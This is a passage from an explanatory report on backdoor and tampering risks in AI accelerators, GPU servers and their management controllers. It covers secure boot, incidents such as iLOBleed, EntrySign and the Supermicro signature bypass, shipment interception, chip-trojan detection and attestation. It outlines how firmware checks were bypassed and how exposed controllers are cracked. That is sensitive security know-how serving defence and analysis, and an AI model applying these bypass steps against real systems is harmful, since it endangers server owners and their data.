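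A device usually starts in stages, and each stage checks the next. The first stage is in boot ROM, memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, and it relies on a key, or the fingerprint of a key, that the maker has fixed in the chip. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the sequence for NVIDIA's H100:

1. The boot ROM of a small security processor checks that processor's firmware and starts it. On some boards, a separate security chip checks the same firmware too.
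2. The driver on the CPU reads the firmware for the GPU System Processor from the server's disk. It sends the security processor the location of the first part, along with its signature.
3. The security processor copies this first part into the GPU, checks the signature and starts it.
4. The first part copies the second, much larger part into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it. This program then manages the GPU.

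The GPU copies the first part before checking it. If it checked first, a compromised server could swap the file between the check and the copy.

A valid signature shows that the firmware came from someone with the signing key, not that it is harmless. The vendor can sign a backdoor, and so can an employee with access to the key, a thief, or a government that can compel any of them. In 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole two of NVIDIA's certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. Nothing suggests that the group also obtained the keys for GPU firmware. In 2023, another group published data stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, and the security company Binarly found firmware signing keys for 57 products in it. A maker can replace a stolen key in its next update, unless the key's fingerprint is permanently fixed in the chip.

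Old firmware also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker can install an official version with a known flaw and exploit the flaw, unless the device refuses to go back to earlier versions.

### What survives a reboot or a reinstall

Persistence is the ability of malicious code to stay on a machine after a restart or cleanup attempt. It depends on where the code is.

| Location of the malicious code | After a restart | After the owner erases the disk and reinstalls the operating system | After a firmware update |
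|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Server's disk | Still there | Gone | Still there |
| Firmware's own memory chip | Still there | Still there | Gone, if the update really replaces it |
| Silicon | Still there | Still there | Still there |

Some firmware is not stored permanently on the chip that runs it. The H100's System Processor receives its software from the server's disk at every start, so a clean reinstall of the driver replaces it. CPU microcode updates are lost when the power goes off, and the BIOS or the operating system has to load them again. The GPU's video BIOS persists because it is stored in a memory chip on the card.

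The update in the third row of the table may not remove malicious firmware, because the firmware already running usually installs the update. Malicious firmware can discard the new version and report success. To be sure of removing the malicious firmware, a technician may have to connect directly to the memory chip and rewrite its contents, or replace the part.

### iLOBleed

A real attack on HPE servers worked this way. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), the Iranian security company Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which intruders hid malware in the firmware of iLO 4, HPE's management controller. Amnpardaz named the malware iLOBleed.

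The malware wiped the server's disks at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled everything would lose it all again. It also blocked firmware updates while displaying a new version number. This deception was easy to spot because HPE had since redesigned the login page, and infected controllers showed the new version number on the old page.

Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or established how they got in. HPE (2022) linked the malware to a flaw it had patched in 2017 and wrote that the newer iLO 5 was not affected. However, *The iLOBleed Implant*, by the American firmware security company Eclypsium, warns that iLO 5 could also be at risk if an attacker can install an older version of its firmware.

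iLOBleed is the clearest evidence that somebody has used malicious server firmware for sabotage. There is no sign that HPE planted it.

### The MegaRAC login flaw

Other cases began as programming or design mistakes. One, cataloged as CVE-2024-54085, was in MegaRAC, management controller firmware that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers.

A MegaRAC controller accepts some commands from its own server without the usual login. It identified these commands by an address in the request header, which the sender writes, so an outsider could make a request seem to come from the server. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* includes a short program that used this flaw to create an administrator account on an HPE Cray XD670, a server that holds eight NVIDIA GPUs.

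AMI released a fix in March 2025, which each server maker then had to build into its own updates. On June 25, 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies until July 16 to deal with it, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. It was the first management controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. No one has shown that the flaw was deliberate. CISA's list does not identify the attackers or their victims.

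Eclypsium warns that an intruder could use the controller to restart a server endlessly or to raise the voltage until components are permanently damaged. Someone could therefore shut down an AI cluster remotely even if none of its accelerators had a kill switch.

NVIDIA's security researchers have studied AMI's firmware too, because systems such as the DGX H100 depend on management controllers. Their paper, *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working attacks. In one test, the researchers used the controller to write directly to the memory chip that holds the server's startup settings, and switched off the check of the operating system's signature. AMI patched the flaws. The work shows that secure boot on one part of a server may not help if an attacker controls another part.

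### Supermicro's three fixes

Supermicro, an American company that makes many of the servers used for AI, had a flaw in the signature check itself. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, a report for Binarly, explains how it worked. Each firmware file contains a table listing its signed regions. The controller calculated a fingerprint of the regions in the table and checked it against Supermicro's signature. But the table came from the same file that the controller was supposed to be checking, so an attacker with administrator access to the controller could:

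1. move the original code to an unused part of the file,
2. change the table so that it pointed to the code's new location, and
3. put malicious code where the original had been.

The controller found the original code, confirmed its signature, and installed the file with the malicious code in it.

NVIDIA's researchers found the first version of this flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025 that limited where the regions could be. Ivanov got around it by inserting a second table ahead of the real one. Supermicro's next fix required the table to be at a fixed position and to list a region that covered this position. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes satisfying that rule with an unsigned region one byte long. A third round of fixes, in January 2026, blocked the attack.

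One of the boards also had a feature that checks firmware at every start. It checked only the bootloader, the small program that starts the rest of the firmware, so Ivanov's altered operating system still ran.

A saboteur inside Supermicro could have planted a flaw like this, but fixes also often fail repeatedly when a company corrects only the example in a bug report and leaves the underlying design unchanged. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the official record of one of the flaws, includes CISA's assessment that there was no known exploitation. Ivanov noted that Supermicro was still signing firmware with the same keys after the last fix. The new checks stopped him from reinstalling the older, vulnerable versions, but those versions still have valid signatures.

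### EntrySign

AMD signs its microcode updates, but a flaw in its processors called EntrySign let an attacker change an update without changing its fingerprint. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes an account by the Google researchers who discovered how to forge the updates.

AMD had calculated the fingerprints with CMAC, a function that lets two parties with a shared secret key confirm that a message is genuine. CMAC isn't safe as a hash function, because anyone with the key can adjust a different file to produce the same fingerprint. Every processor also needed the same key to check updates, so extracting it from one chip would expose all the others.

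The researchers got the key from an old Zen 1 processor and recognized it as the example key in a NIST publication. AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. They could then create their own signing keys with the same fingerprint as AMD's, and the processor accepted them. In a demonstration, they made the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time.

Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in December. The flaw became public in February 2025, after the computer maker ASUS mentioned the patch on its website too early. AMD later added its newest generation, including server chips, to the list of affected products, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), an operating system update isn't enough, and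 owners need a new BIOS from their computer's maker.

EntrySign matters for AI because many accelerators share a server with AMD processors. The H100 system that Gu and colleagues studied had two Zen 4 processors. But an attacker needs full control of the operating system before using EntrySign, and must reload the malicious microcode after each restart.

The choice of key is good evidence that this was a mistake. A spy agency would want a backdoor that only it could open, and this key was in a public document.

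### GPU servers in 2026

Most cases reported in 2026 concern ways into the management controller. In July, researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 controllers reachable from the public internet, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Two-thirds gave a stranger a value calculated from the administrator's password, a weakness publicly known since 2013. The stranger can then test password guesses against this value on another computer, without causing failed logins that the owner might notice.

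Supermicro gives each new server its own password of ten capital letters, which sounds safe enough. The number of possible passwords is

26¹⁰ ≈ 141 trillion

Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try every possible factory password in about an hour, at roughly 39 billion guesses per second. Lava tested two controllers at an American company that rents out GPU servers and recovered both factory passwords. The company closed the exposure after Lava reported it. The login page of another exposed controller, an HPE iLO 4, displayed a ransom demand, so somebody had already broken in.

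In August, at the DEF CON hacking conference, HD Moore of the security company runZero presented 123 vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reported that most had no patch yet. Some of the exposed machines contained a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and had a web login that required no password. One flaw was in OpenBMC, open-source firmware used in NVIDIA's BlueField cards and in Supermicro's newest servers. If an attacker requested a privilege level that didn't exist, the firmware checked the login against a default key in its own code instead of the real password.

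Moore called the controllers "effectively a sanctioned backdoor". By Zdziarski's definition they are a documented feature with bad security, although a hard-coded password that Supermicro added is closer to what "backdoor" usually means. Supermicro intended the password to prevent password leaks, but it created another way in. Neither report describes malicious firmware on a GPU, but an intruder who controls the server may not need any.

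### Interception in transit

Someone who handles a server before it reaches its owner can install malicious firmware without breaking in over the network. Files that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency (NSA) show that the agency has done this with network equipment.

In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010. It describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged the devices and sent them on to the targets. Photographs show workers opening a Cisco box. In one case, a device bound for Syria's state telecommunications company contacted the NSA several months later and gave the agency access to the network. Cisco said it did not work with governments to weaken its products, and its chief executive complained to President Obama.

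An NSA catalog that *Der Spiegel* published in 2013 included DEITYBOUNCE, an implant that hid in the BIOS of Dell PowerEdge servers and installed software whenever the operating system started. The catalog dates from about 2008, so it is weak evidence of what would work on a server with secure boot.

These documents are much stronger evidence than the allegations about the H20, because they are the agency's own descriptions of its work. They show that a state can tamper with selected shipments without the maker's help, but not that anyone has done this to an AI accelerator.

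A manufacturer can also rig equipment before shipping it. According to *The Washington Post*, Crypto AG, a Swiss encryption company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned, made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for others. Sealed boxes and trusted couriers would not have protected buyers of the rigged machines, which arrived exactly as the company had built them. An accelerator vendor could easily do the same if it could send different firmware to different customers.

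### Bloomberg's reports on Supermicro

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had planted chips about the size of a grain of rice on Supermicro motherboards at factories in China. The chips supposedly connected to the management controller, contacted outside computers and altered the server's operating system. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources and wrote that the attack had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

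Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined a sample of its boards, including current models and older ones of the type in the article, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and in 2021 published a longer one, citing more than 50 people, which alleged that US investigators had known for years about tampering with Supermicro products. Supermicro rejected that account too.

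The attack is technically possible. In December 2018, security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that altered firmware as it passed from a memory chip to the management controller of a Supermicro board. In 2019, Monta Elkins soldered a chip that cost about $2 into a Cisco firewall and used it to take over the firewall's administrator settings.

But nobody has publicly produced one of the boards that Bloomberg described. If the attack had reached almost 30 companies, many engineers would have had a chance to photograph a chip or save a copy of its code. The story could still be true, because the companies and the government might have kept the boards secret, but without a board it is poor evidence that such an attack took place.

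### Trackers in server shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to reach China illegally. The servers came from Dell and Supermicro and contained NVIDIA and AMD chips. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had trackers about the size of a smartphone on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Dell said it was not aware of any such program.

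The report relied on anonymous sources, but smugglers evidently believed the trackers existed. US court filings describe an alleged smuggler telling a partner to check servers for trackers. One of Reuters' sources had also seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them from servers.

A tracker of this kind is separate from the accelerator and gives nobody control over the chip, so it is not evidence that NVIDIA's chips contain a backdoor. It does show that US agents can open a shipment and leave something in it without the buyer's knowledge. An agency with that access could also alter firmware, although Reuters did not report that anyone had.

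### Smuggled and resold hardware

Export controls have created a black market in which buyers know little about where their servers have been. According to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, in 2025 US investigators broke up a suspected smuggling ring that had allegedly replaced the NVIDIA labels on shipments with those of a fake company. In 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China.

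A smuggled server may pass through several warehouses and shell companies, and someone may open it to look for trackers. Anyone who handles it could change the firmware or replace a part. False labels and paperwork make it harder to match the machine to its maker's records. A seller who is already breaking the law has little to lose from hiding a repair.

A buyer of unauthorized chips can't easily get help from NVIDIA, which has said it provides service and support only for authorized products. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen repaired NVIDIA's AI chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. Most repairs are probably honest, but a repairer may replace components and firmware that the owner can't check. Some buyers may also keep running firmware with known flaws because they fear that contacting NVIDIA for updates or attestation would reveal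 where the chips are.

In 2020, the Finnish security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco network switches and found that both bypassed the secure boot checks, one of them by using an extra chip. The owner had noticed the fakes only when a software update stopped them from working. F-Secure found no backdoor and concluded that the makers had probably just wanted to sell copies that ran Cisco's software, but a spy could use the same method.

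Legal resale and rental carry a smaller version of this risk. In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated an attack called Cloudborne on servers that IBM's cloud rents out whole. It made a harmless change to the management controller's firmware, returned the server and later found the change still there. A malicious tenant could have used this method to spy on the next customer. IBM responded by rewriting the controllers' firmware between customers. A buyer of second-hand servers can also rewrite the firmware, ideally by writing directly to the memory chips that store it.

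### Where network isolation helps

Isolation is most useful against outsiders who exploit accidental flaws. The MegaRAC attack and Lava's password guessing both require a connection to the management controller. Cloudflare, a large network company, makes its management networks reachable only from inside each data center and requires administrators to connect through a guarded intermediate machine.

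Owners don't always achieve the isolation they intend. Network World explains that on many servers, the management controller shares a network port with the server. If the controller's settings reset, it may request an address on whatever network the cable leads to, including a public one. A separate management network can still be compromised through the machines on it. With the new flaws Moore found, about one in three controllers on the internal networks runZero sampled were easy to take over. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* warns that an intruder could use a compromised controller to move between networks. A compromised server can also send commands to its own controller over an internal link that no firewall covers, unless the owner disables that link.

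An air gap would also stop an implant like the one in the Syrian equipment from contacting its makers. A tracker with its own mobile connection could still transmit, though a steel rack might block its signal.

Isolation does not stop malicious firmware that needs no outside instructions. iLOBleed wiped disks on a schedule, and an implant installed before delivery could do the same on a machine with no network connection. An owner could block malicious updates by refusing all updates, but the firmware would then keep every flaw it had at delivery.

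## Can a buyer check that a chip has no backdoor?

An owner who isolates a cluster and refuses every update still has to trust the hardware and firmware as they arrived. Tests can reveal a backdoor, and one reproducible example is proof. Showing that a chip has none is much harder, because a tester would have to rule out a trigger in every possible sequence of inputs over the chip's working life.

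Suppose a trojan activates when one particular 64-bit value reaches it. There are 2⁶⁴ such values, so a random test has a chance of about 1 in 18 billion billion of hitting the right one. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take centuries:

2⁶⁴ values ÷ 1 billion per second ≈ 18 billion seconds ≈ 585 years

A large cluster could go through the values much faster, but the attacker only has to choose a longer pattern.

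If a tester tries n random inputs and nothing goes wrong, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all inputs activate a backdoor. After a billion clean tests, that limit is 3 in a billion, which is still 55 billion times the fraction of inputs that match the 64-bit trigger.

### Functional tests and measurements

A functional test gives the chip inputs and checks its outputs against the correct ones. This works best on trojans that are always active, provided the tests include an input that exposes them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* presents two trojans for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two or three cells, the standard building blocks of a layout, makes the processor give every program the operating system's privileges. Ordinary programs would still run normally. The trojan would become obvious only when a program managed to read protected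 memory, so testers need to check that forbidden actions fail. If the trojan also had a rare trigger, even that test would usually miss it.

An inactive trojan can still have physical effects, because its gates use a little power and slow the wires they connect to. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes methods that measure these effects and compare them with measurements from a "golden chip", a sample the tester trusts.

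On an accelerator, the difference in power draw would be tiny. King's login trojan would account for about one 15-millionth of an H100's transistors. If it used power in proportion, it would add about 50 microwatts to the 700 watts the H100 can draw, far less than the difference between two untampered chips of the same model. Testers can improve their chances of detecting a trojan by running one small part of the chip at a time. Designers can also build in ring oscillators, loops of gates whose switching speed changes if someone alters the circuit around them, but a malicious factory could tamper with these sensors too.

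Golden chips are hard to obtain, because if the factory may be malicious, every chip it makes is suspect. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a factory could use a separate set of masks to put a trojan in only part of a batch, so dismantling a few chips would not clear the rest. If one chip in 100 had the trojan, a buyer who dismantled ten would have a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad chip, the buyer would need to dismantle about 300. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $9 million, plus the cost of examining them.

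If the vendor put the same backdoor in every chip, the samples would all match and comparing them would reveal nothing.

### Photographing the layers of a chip

An inspector can also strip a chip down, which destroys it, and photograph its circuits with a scanning electron microscope. The best public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team had the finished chips and the design files for four manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers (nm). Smaller numbers mean smaller, denser circuits.

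The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one of them altered the design files instead. The others looked for mismatches without knowing what had changed or where. They took several thousand images of the lowest layers, and their software compared each cell with the design. They found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000.

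*Invisible Inversions* gives a breakdown for 24 of the changes, in which one cell replaced another. It also tests a new method that compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the same images.

| Generation | Swapped cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the new method | False alarms with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
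| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The new method's perfect detection rate depends on which cells the researchers swapped. The 28 nm chip used five pairs of cells that do different things but have identical via patterns. Some pairs consisted of an inverter, which flips a bit, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The 28 nm version of the Ibex trojan swaps these kinds of cells, and neither method could reliably detect it.

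A chip designer can prevent such swaps by not using the nine cell types involved, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% in a 28 nm test design. A malicious factory could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

Designers can also try to arrange a layout so that a trojan won't fit. In a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totaling 23 designers tried this on 7 nm layouts. Even their highly optimized layouts had some weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

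### Would imaging work on an accelerator?

NVIDIA's Hopper chips use a manufacturing process several generations newer than 28 nm. *Invisible Inversions* finds that cells looked more alike at 28 nm than in the three older generations, even after correcting for poor images, and predicts that the trend will continue. Dirt also becomes a bigger problem as circuits shrink. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nm.

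The number of false alarms would also be a serious problem. If a quarter of the H100's 80 billion transistors are in standard cells, with four transistors in each, the chip has 5 billion of these cells. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, people would have to check about 1.7 million false alarms. A cleaner laboratory and better microscopes would reduce that number. A government might consider the work worthwhile for one important chip, but an ordinary buyer would not.

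A buyer also lacks the original layout. Even if the buyer had it, imaging would show only that the factory had built what the vendor sent. The 2023 study and its follow-up both assume that the original design is trustworthy, so a backdoor the vendor had put in the layout would count as a match.

Without the layout, a buyer could try to reconstruct the circuit from the photographs and search it for anything suspicious. A 2025 contest at ICCAD, a conference on chip-design software, tested the search step. Contestants received lists of gates and wires, with no trusted version for comparison, and had to decide which circuits contained trojans. On the 20 clean circuits in the final test, the top five teams were right only 70% of the time.

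Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, did much better with hand-written rules. Their program found all 40 circuits with trojans and cleared 19 of the 20 clean ones. But they wrote the rules for the ten types of trojan in the contest, so the result doesn't show how well the program would find a new type. Several of the rules also used wire names to work out which wires belonged together, and photographs of a chip don't contain those names.

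### Reading the design code

Reviewing the design code is the most direct way to look for a backdoor that the vendor put there. Reviewers can also use formal verification, in which software proves that a rule holds for every possible input. They could prove, for example, that no request reaches memory without a permission check. Such a proof avoids the problem of the 64-bit trigger because it covers every value. However, reviewers have to think of the right rule, and a large design can be too complex for the software to handle. The proof also covers only the design, not the chip that the factory makes from it.

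Researchers increasingly use AI models to search chip designs for trojans, and the results depend heavily on how they test them. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many trojans a program finds with how often its alarms are right. But the test used small, single-module designs, about 80% of which contained a trojan written by an AI model. A real chip might have 10,000 modules and one trojan, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean modules would give reviewers about 100 false alarms to check.

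The survey *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) reports that another tool, VeriCWEty, was right 89% of the time when it flagged serious weaknesses in chip code.

Some of these tools may be comparing code more than reasoning about it. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 50 flaws planted in an open-source security chip. When the models had access to the original code, they found 75% to 83% of the flaws. After the researchers rewrote the flawed code to look different but work the same way, detection fell to about half, and only about 15% of the models' reports were correct.

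A buyer has no clean original either, so the lower figures are probably closer to what an inspection with those models would achieve. They may still be too low, because the researchers rewrote the code specifically to mislead AI models.

Newer models do better when they know what the design is supposed to protect. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, gave teams of AI agents a short description of each project's security rules. Some agents looked for flaws in open-source security firmware and chip code, others challenged their findings, and another tried to reproduce each flaw in a test. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown flaws, including some in Caliptra, a security block for data center chips. On one part of Caliptra's firmware, 83% to 100% of the reports were correct, depending on the model.

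But the agents missed many flaws. They found 10 of the 34 known flaws in Caliptra when using Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 17 when using Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the searching agents found 18, but the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight of them. Results also varied between runs, and 16 of the 25 issues found across five runs appeared in only one. Repeating the search therefore helps, but a single search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no flaws.

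A clean result from an AI-written test can be even weaker evidence. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) found that such tests often failed to check the intended security property. Hasan and colleagues, who used AI to write the tests for NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design, argue that engineers need to back up AI output with simulation and formal proof.

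Most of these tools look for accidental flaws, but they can also find backdoors disguised as mistakes. Access to the design code is a bigger obstacle for buyers, because NVIDIA doesn't publish it for its commercial accelerators. A government could demand to see the code as a condition of sale, but it would then need evidence that the chips matched the code.

### How GPU attestation works

Attestation lets an owner check a working chip without dismantling it. Secure boot makes the GPU check its own firmware, while attestation gives the owner a signed report to check. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process for the H100, which supports attestation as part of NVIDIA's confidential computing system:

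1. During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique secret key, permanently fixed in the chip. NVIDIA issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by calculating fingerprints of it. It combines some of these measurements with its built-in secret to create a second key, the attestation key.
3. The owner's software collects a chain of certificates that connects the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.
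4. The GPU sends a report containing 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key.
5. The software checks the signature. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report. If any value doesn't match, the GPU fails.

In Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA makes the comparison itself. The agent sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA runs these checks daily or whenever the customer asks.

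If a GPU passes attestation, that is good evidence that it is genuine and running firmware that NVIDIA approved. An owner could use attestation to detect many counterfeits, as well as GPU firmware that someone altered during shipping or repair.

A passing attestation report is not evidence that NVIDIA's design has no backdoor. NVIDIA supplies the reference values, so if it had put a backdoor in its official firmware, the measurements would still match. They don't cover the chip's circuits, so a GPU with a trojan built into its circuits at the factory would also pass. The report also doesn't cover the server's management controller, which the owner has to check separately.

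An owner with an air-gapped system can't contact NVIDIA's servers during the check, so they would have to bring in the reference values and certificate information on a disc.

### What outsiders can see inside NVIDIA's system

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its main drivers and attestation tools, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University could study part of the system closely. They recorded the messages passing between the server and the GPU and identified 1,588 types of command. They also found that confidential mode left some control information unencrypted. Someone who controlled the server could use that information to track commands to the GPU and possibly repeat or reorder them. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA.

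Researchers studying the security of NVIDIA's GPUs could not read the firmware inside the GPU or the closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. They could only make an informed guess about how data moved by CUDA is protected. They also could not establish which of the GPU's security processors produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk named one and the company's patents named another.

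The researchers also tried to read the GPU's control registers from the server at about 4.2 million addresses. In normal mode, 8% of the addresses returned a value other than zero or an error code. Confidential mode hid nearly all of these, but 1,042 addresses still returned values, and no public document explains what each one does. An address that returned zero could have been unused or hidden.

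Complex chips often have undocumented registers, and nothing suggests that these belong to a backdoor. But the iPhone spyware case showed that attackers can exploit undocumented registers. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why they need to remain accessible.

### What an owner can do

Since no available inspection can rule out a backdoor, an owner has to limit what one could do.

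| Measure | Threat it reduces | Threat it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Block outgoing traffic by default | A chip or server that contacts an unlisted address | Data hidden in permitted traffic, and sabotage |
| Put management controllers on a separate, restricted network | Break-ins through a controller, and data leaving through one | Malicious controller firmware that needs no connection |
| Enable the IOMMU | A GPU that reads or changes any part of main memory | Attacks on the driver through shared memory, and misuse of data already on the GPU |
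| Record custody | Tampering during shipping, storage or repair | A backdoor added by the vendor or factory |
| Mix vendors and compare results | Wrong answers or a shutdown affecting one vendor's chips | Data leaks, and trojans whose triggers don't appear in the work compared |

The first three measures are the obvious place to start because they mostly require changes to settings and cabling. An operator should measure how much the IOMMU slows the cluster before turning it off for speed. The owner should log blocked connections and investigate any they can't attribute to the installed software.

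Custody records are most useful if they start before anything goes wrong. On delivery, an owner can note serial numbers, photograph the boards, and copy the firmware to compare with the maker's files. If something looks wrong a year later, an investigator can use these records to work out whether a part has changed and who handled it. *Invisible Inversions* recommends similar records and strict access controls for the design files that chip companies send to factories, before anyone spends money on inspecting chips with microscopes.

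Mixing vendors is the most expensive measure, because the owner's software has to run on both kinds of chip. Chips from rival companies may also come from the same factory, so their supply chains aren't always independent.

A chip designer can build checks into the machine itself, but the buyer of a finished GPU can't add them. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (Palumbo and Salvador, 2025) describes a small checker placed between an untrusted processor and its memory. When someone installs a program, the checker stores a few check bits for each instruction. It recalculates them every time the processor fetches an instruction, and raises an alarm if they don't match. In tests on a 50 MHz processor, it caught every simulated attack while adding less than 1% to the logic. It detects only trojans that make the processor run the wrong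 instructions, and it assumes that the factory and the checker's designers are honest.

Using several vendors can also make spying easier, because each additional kind of chip that holds a copy of the weights gives another company, and everyone in its supply chain, a chance to steal them. An owner who mainly fears wrong answers or a sudden shutdown has good reason to buy from two vendors, but one who mainly fears theft may do better to keep the most valuable model on a single vendor's chips and spend the money on isolating them.
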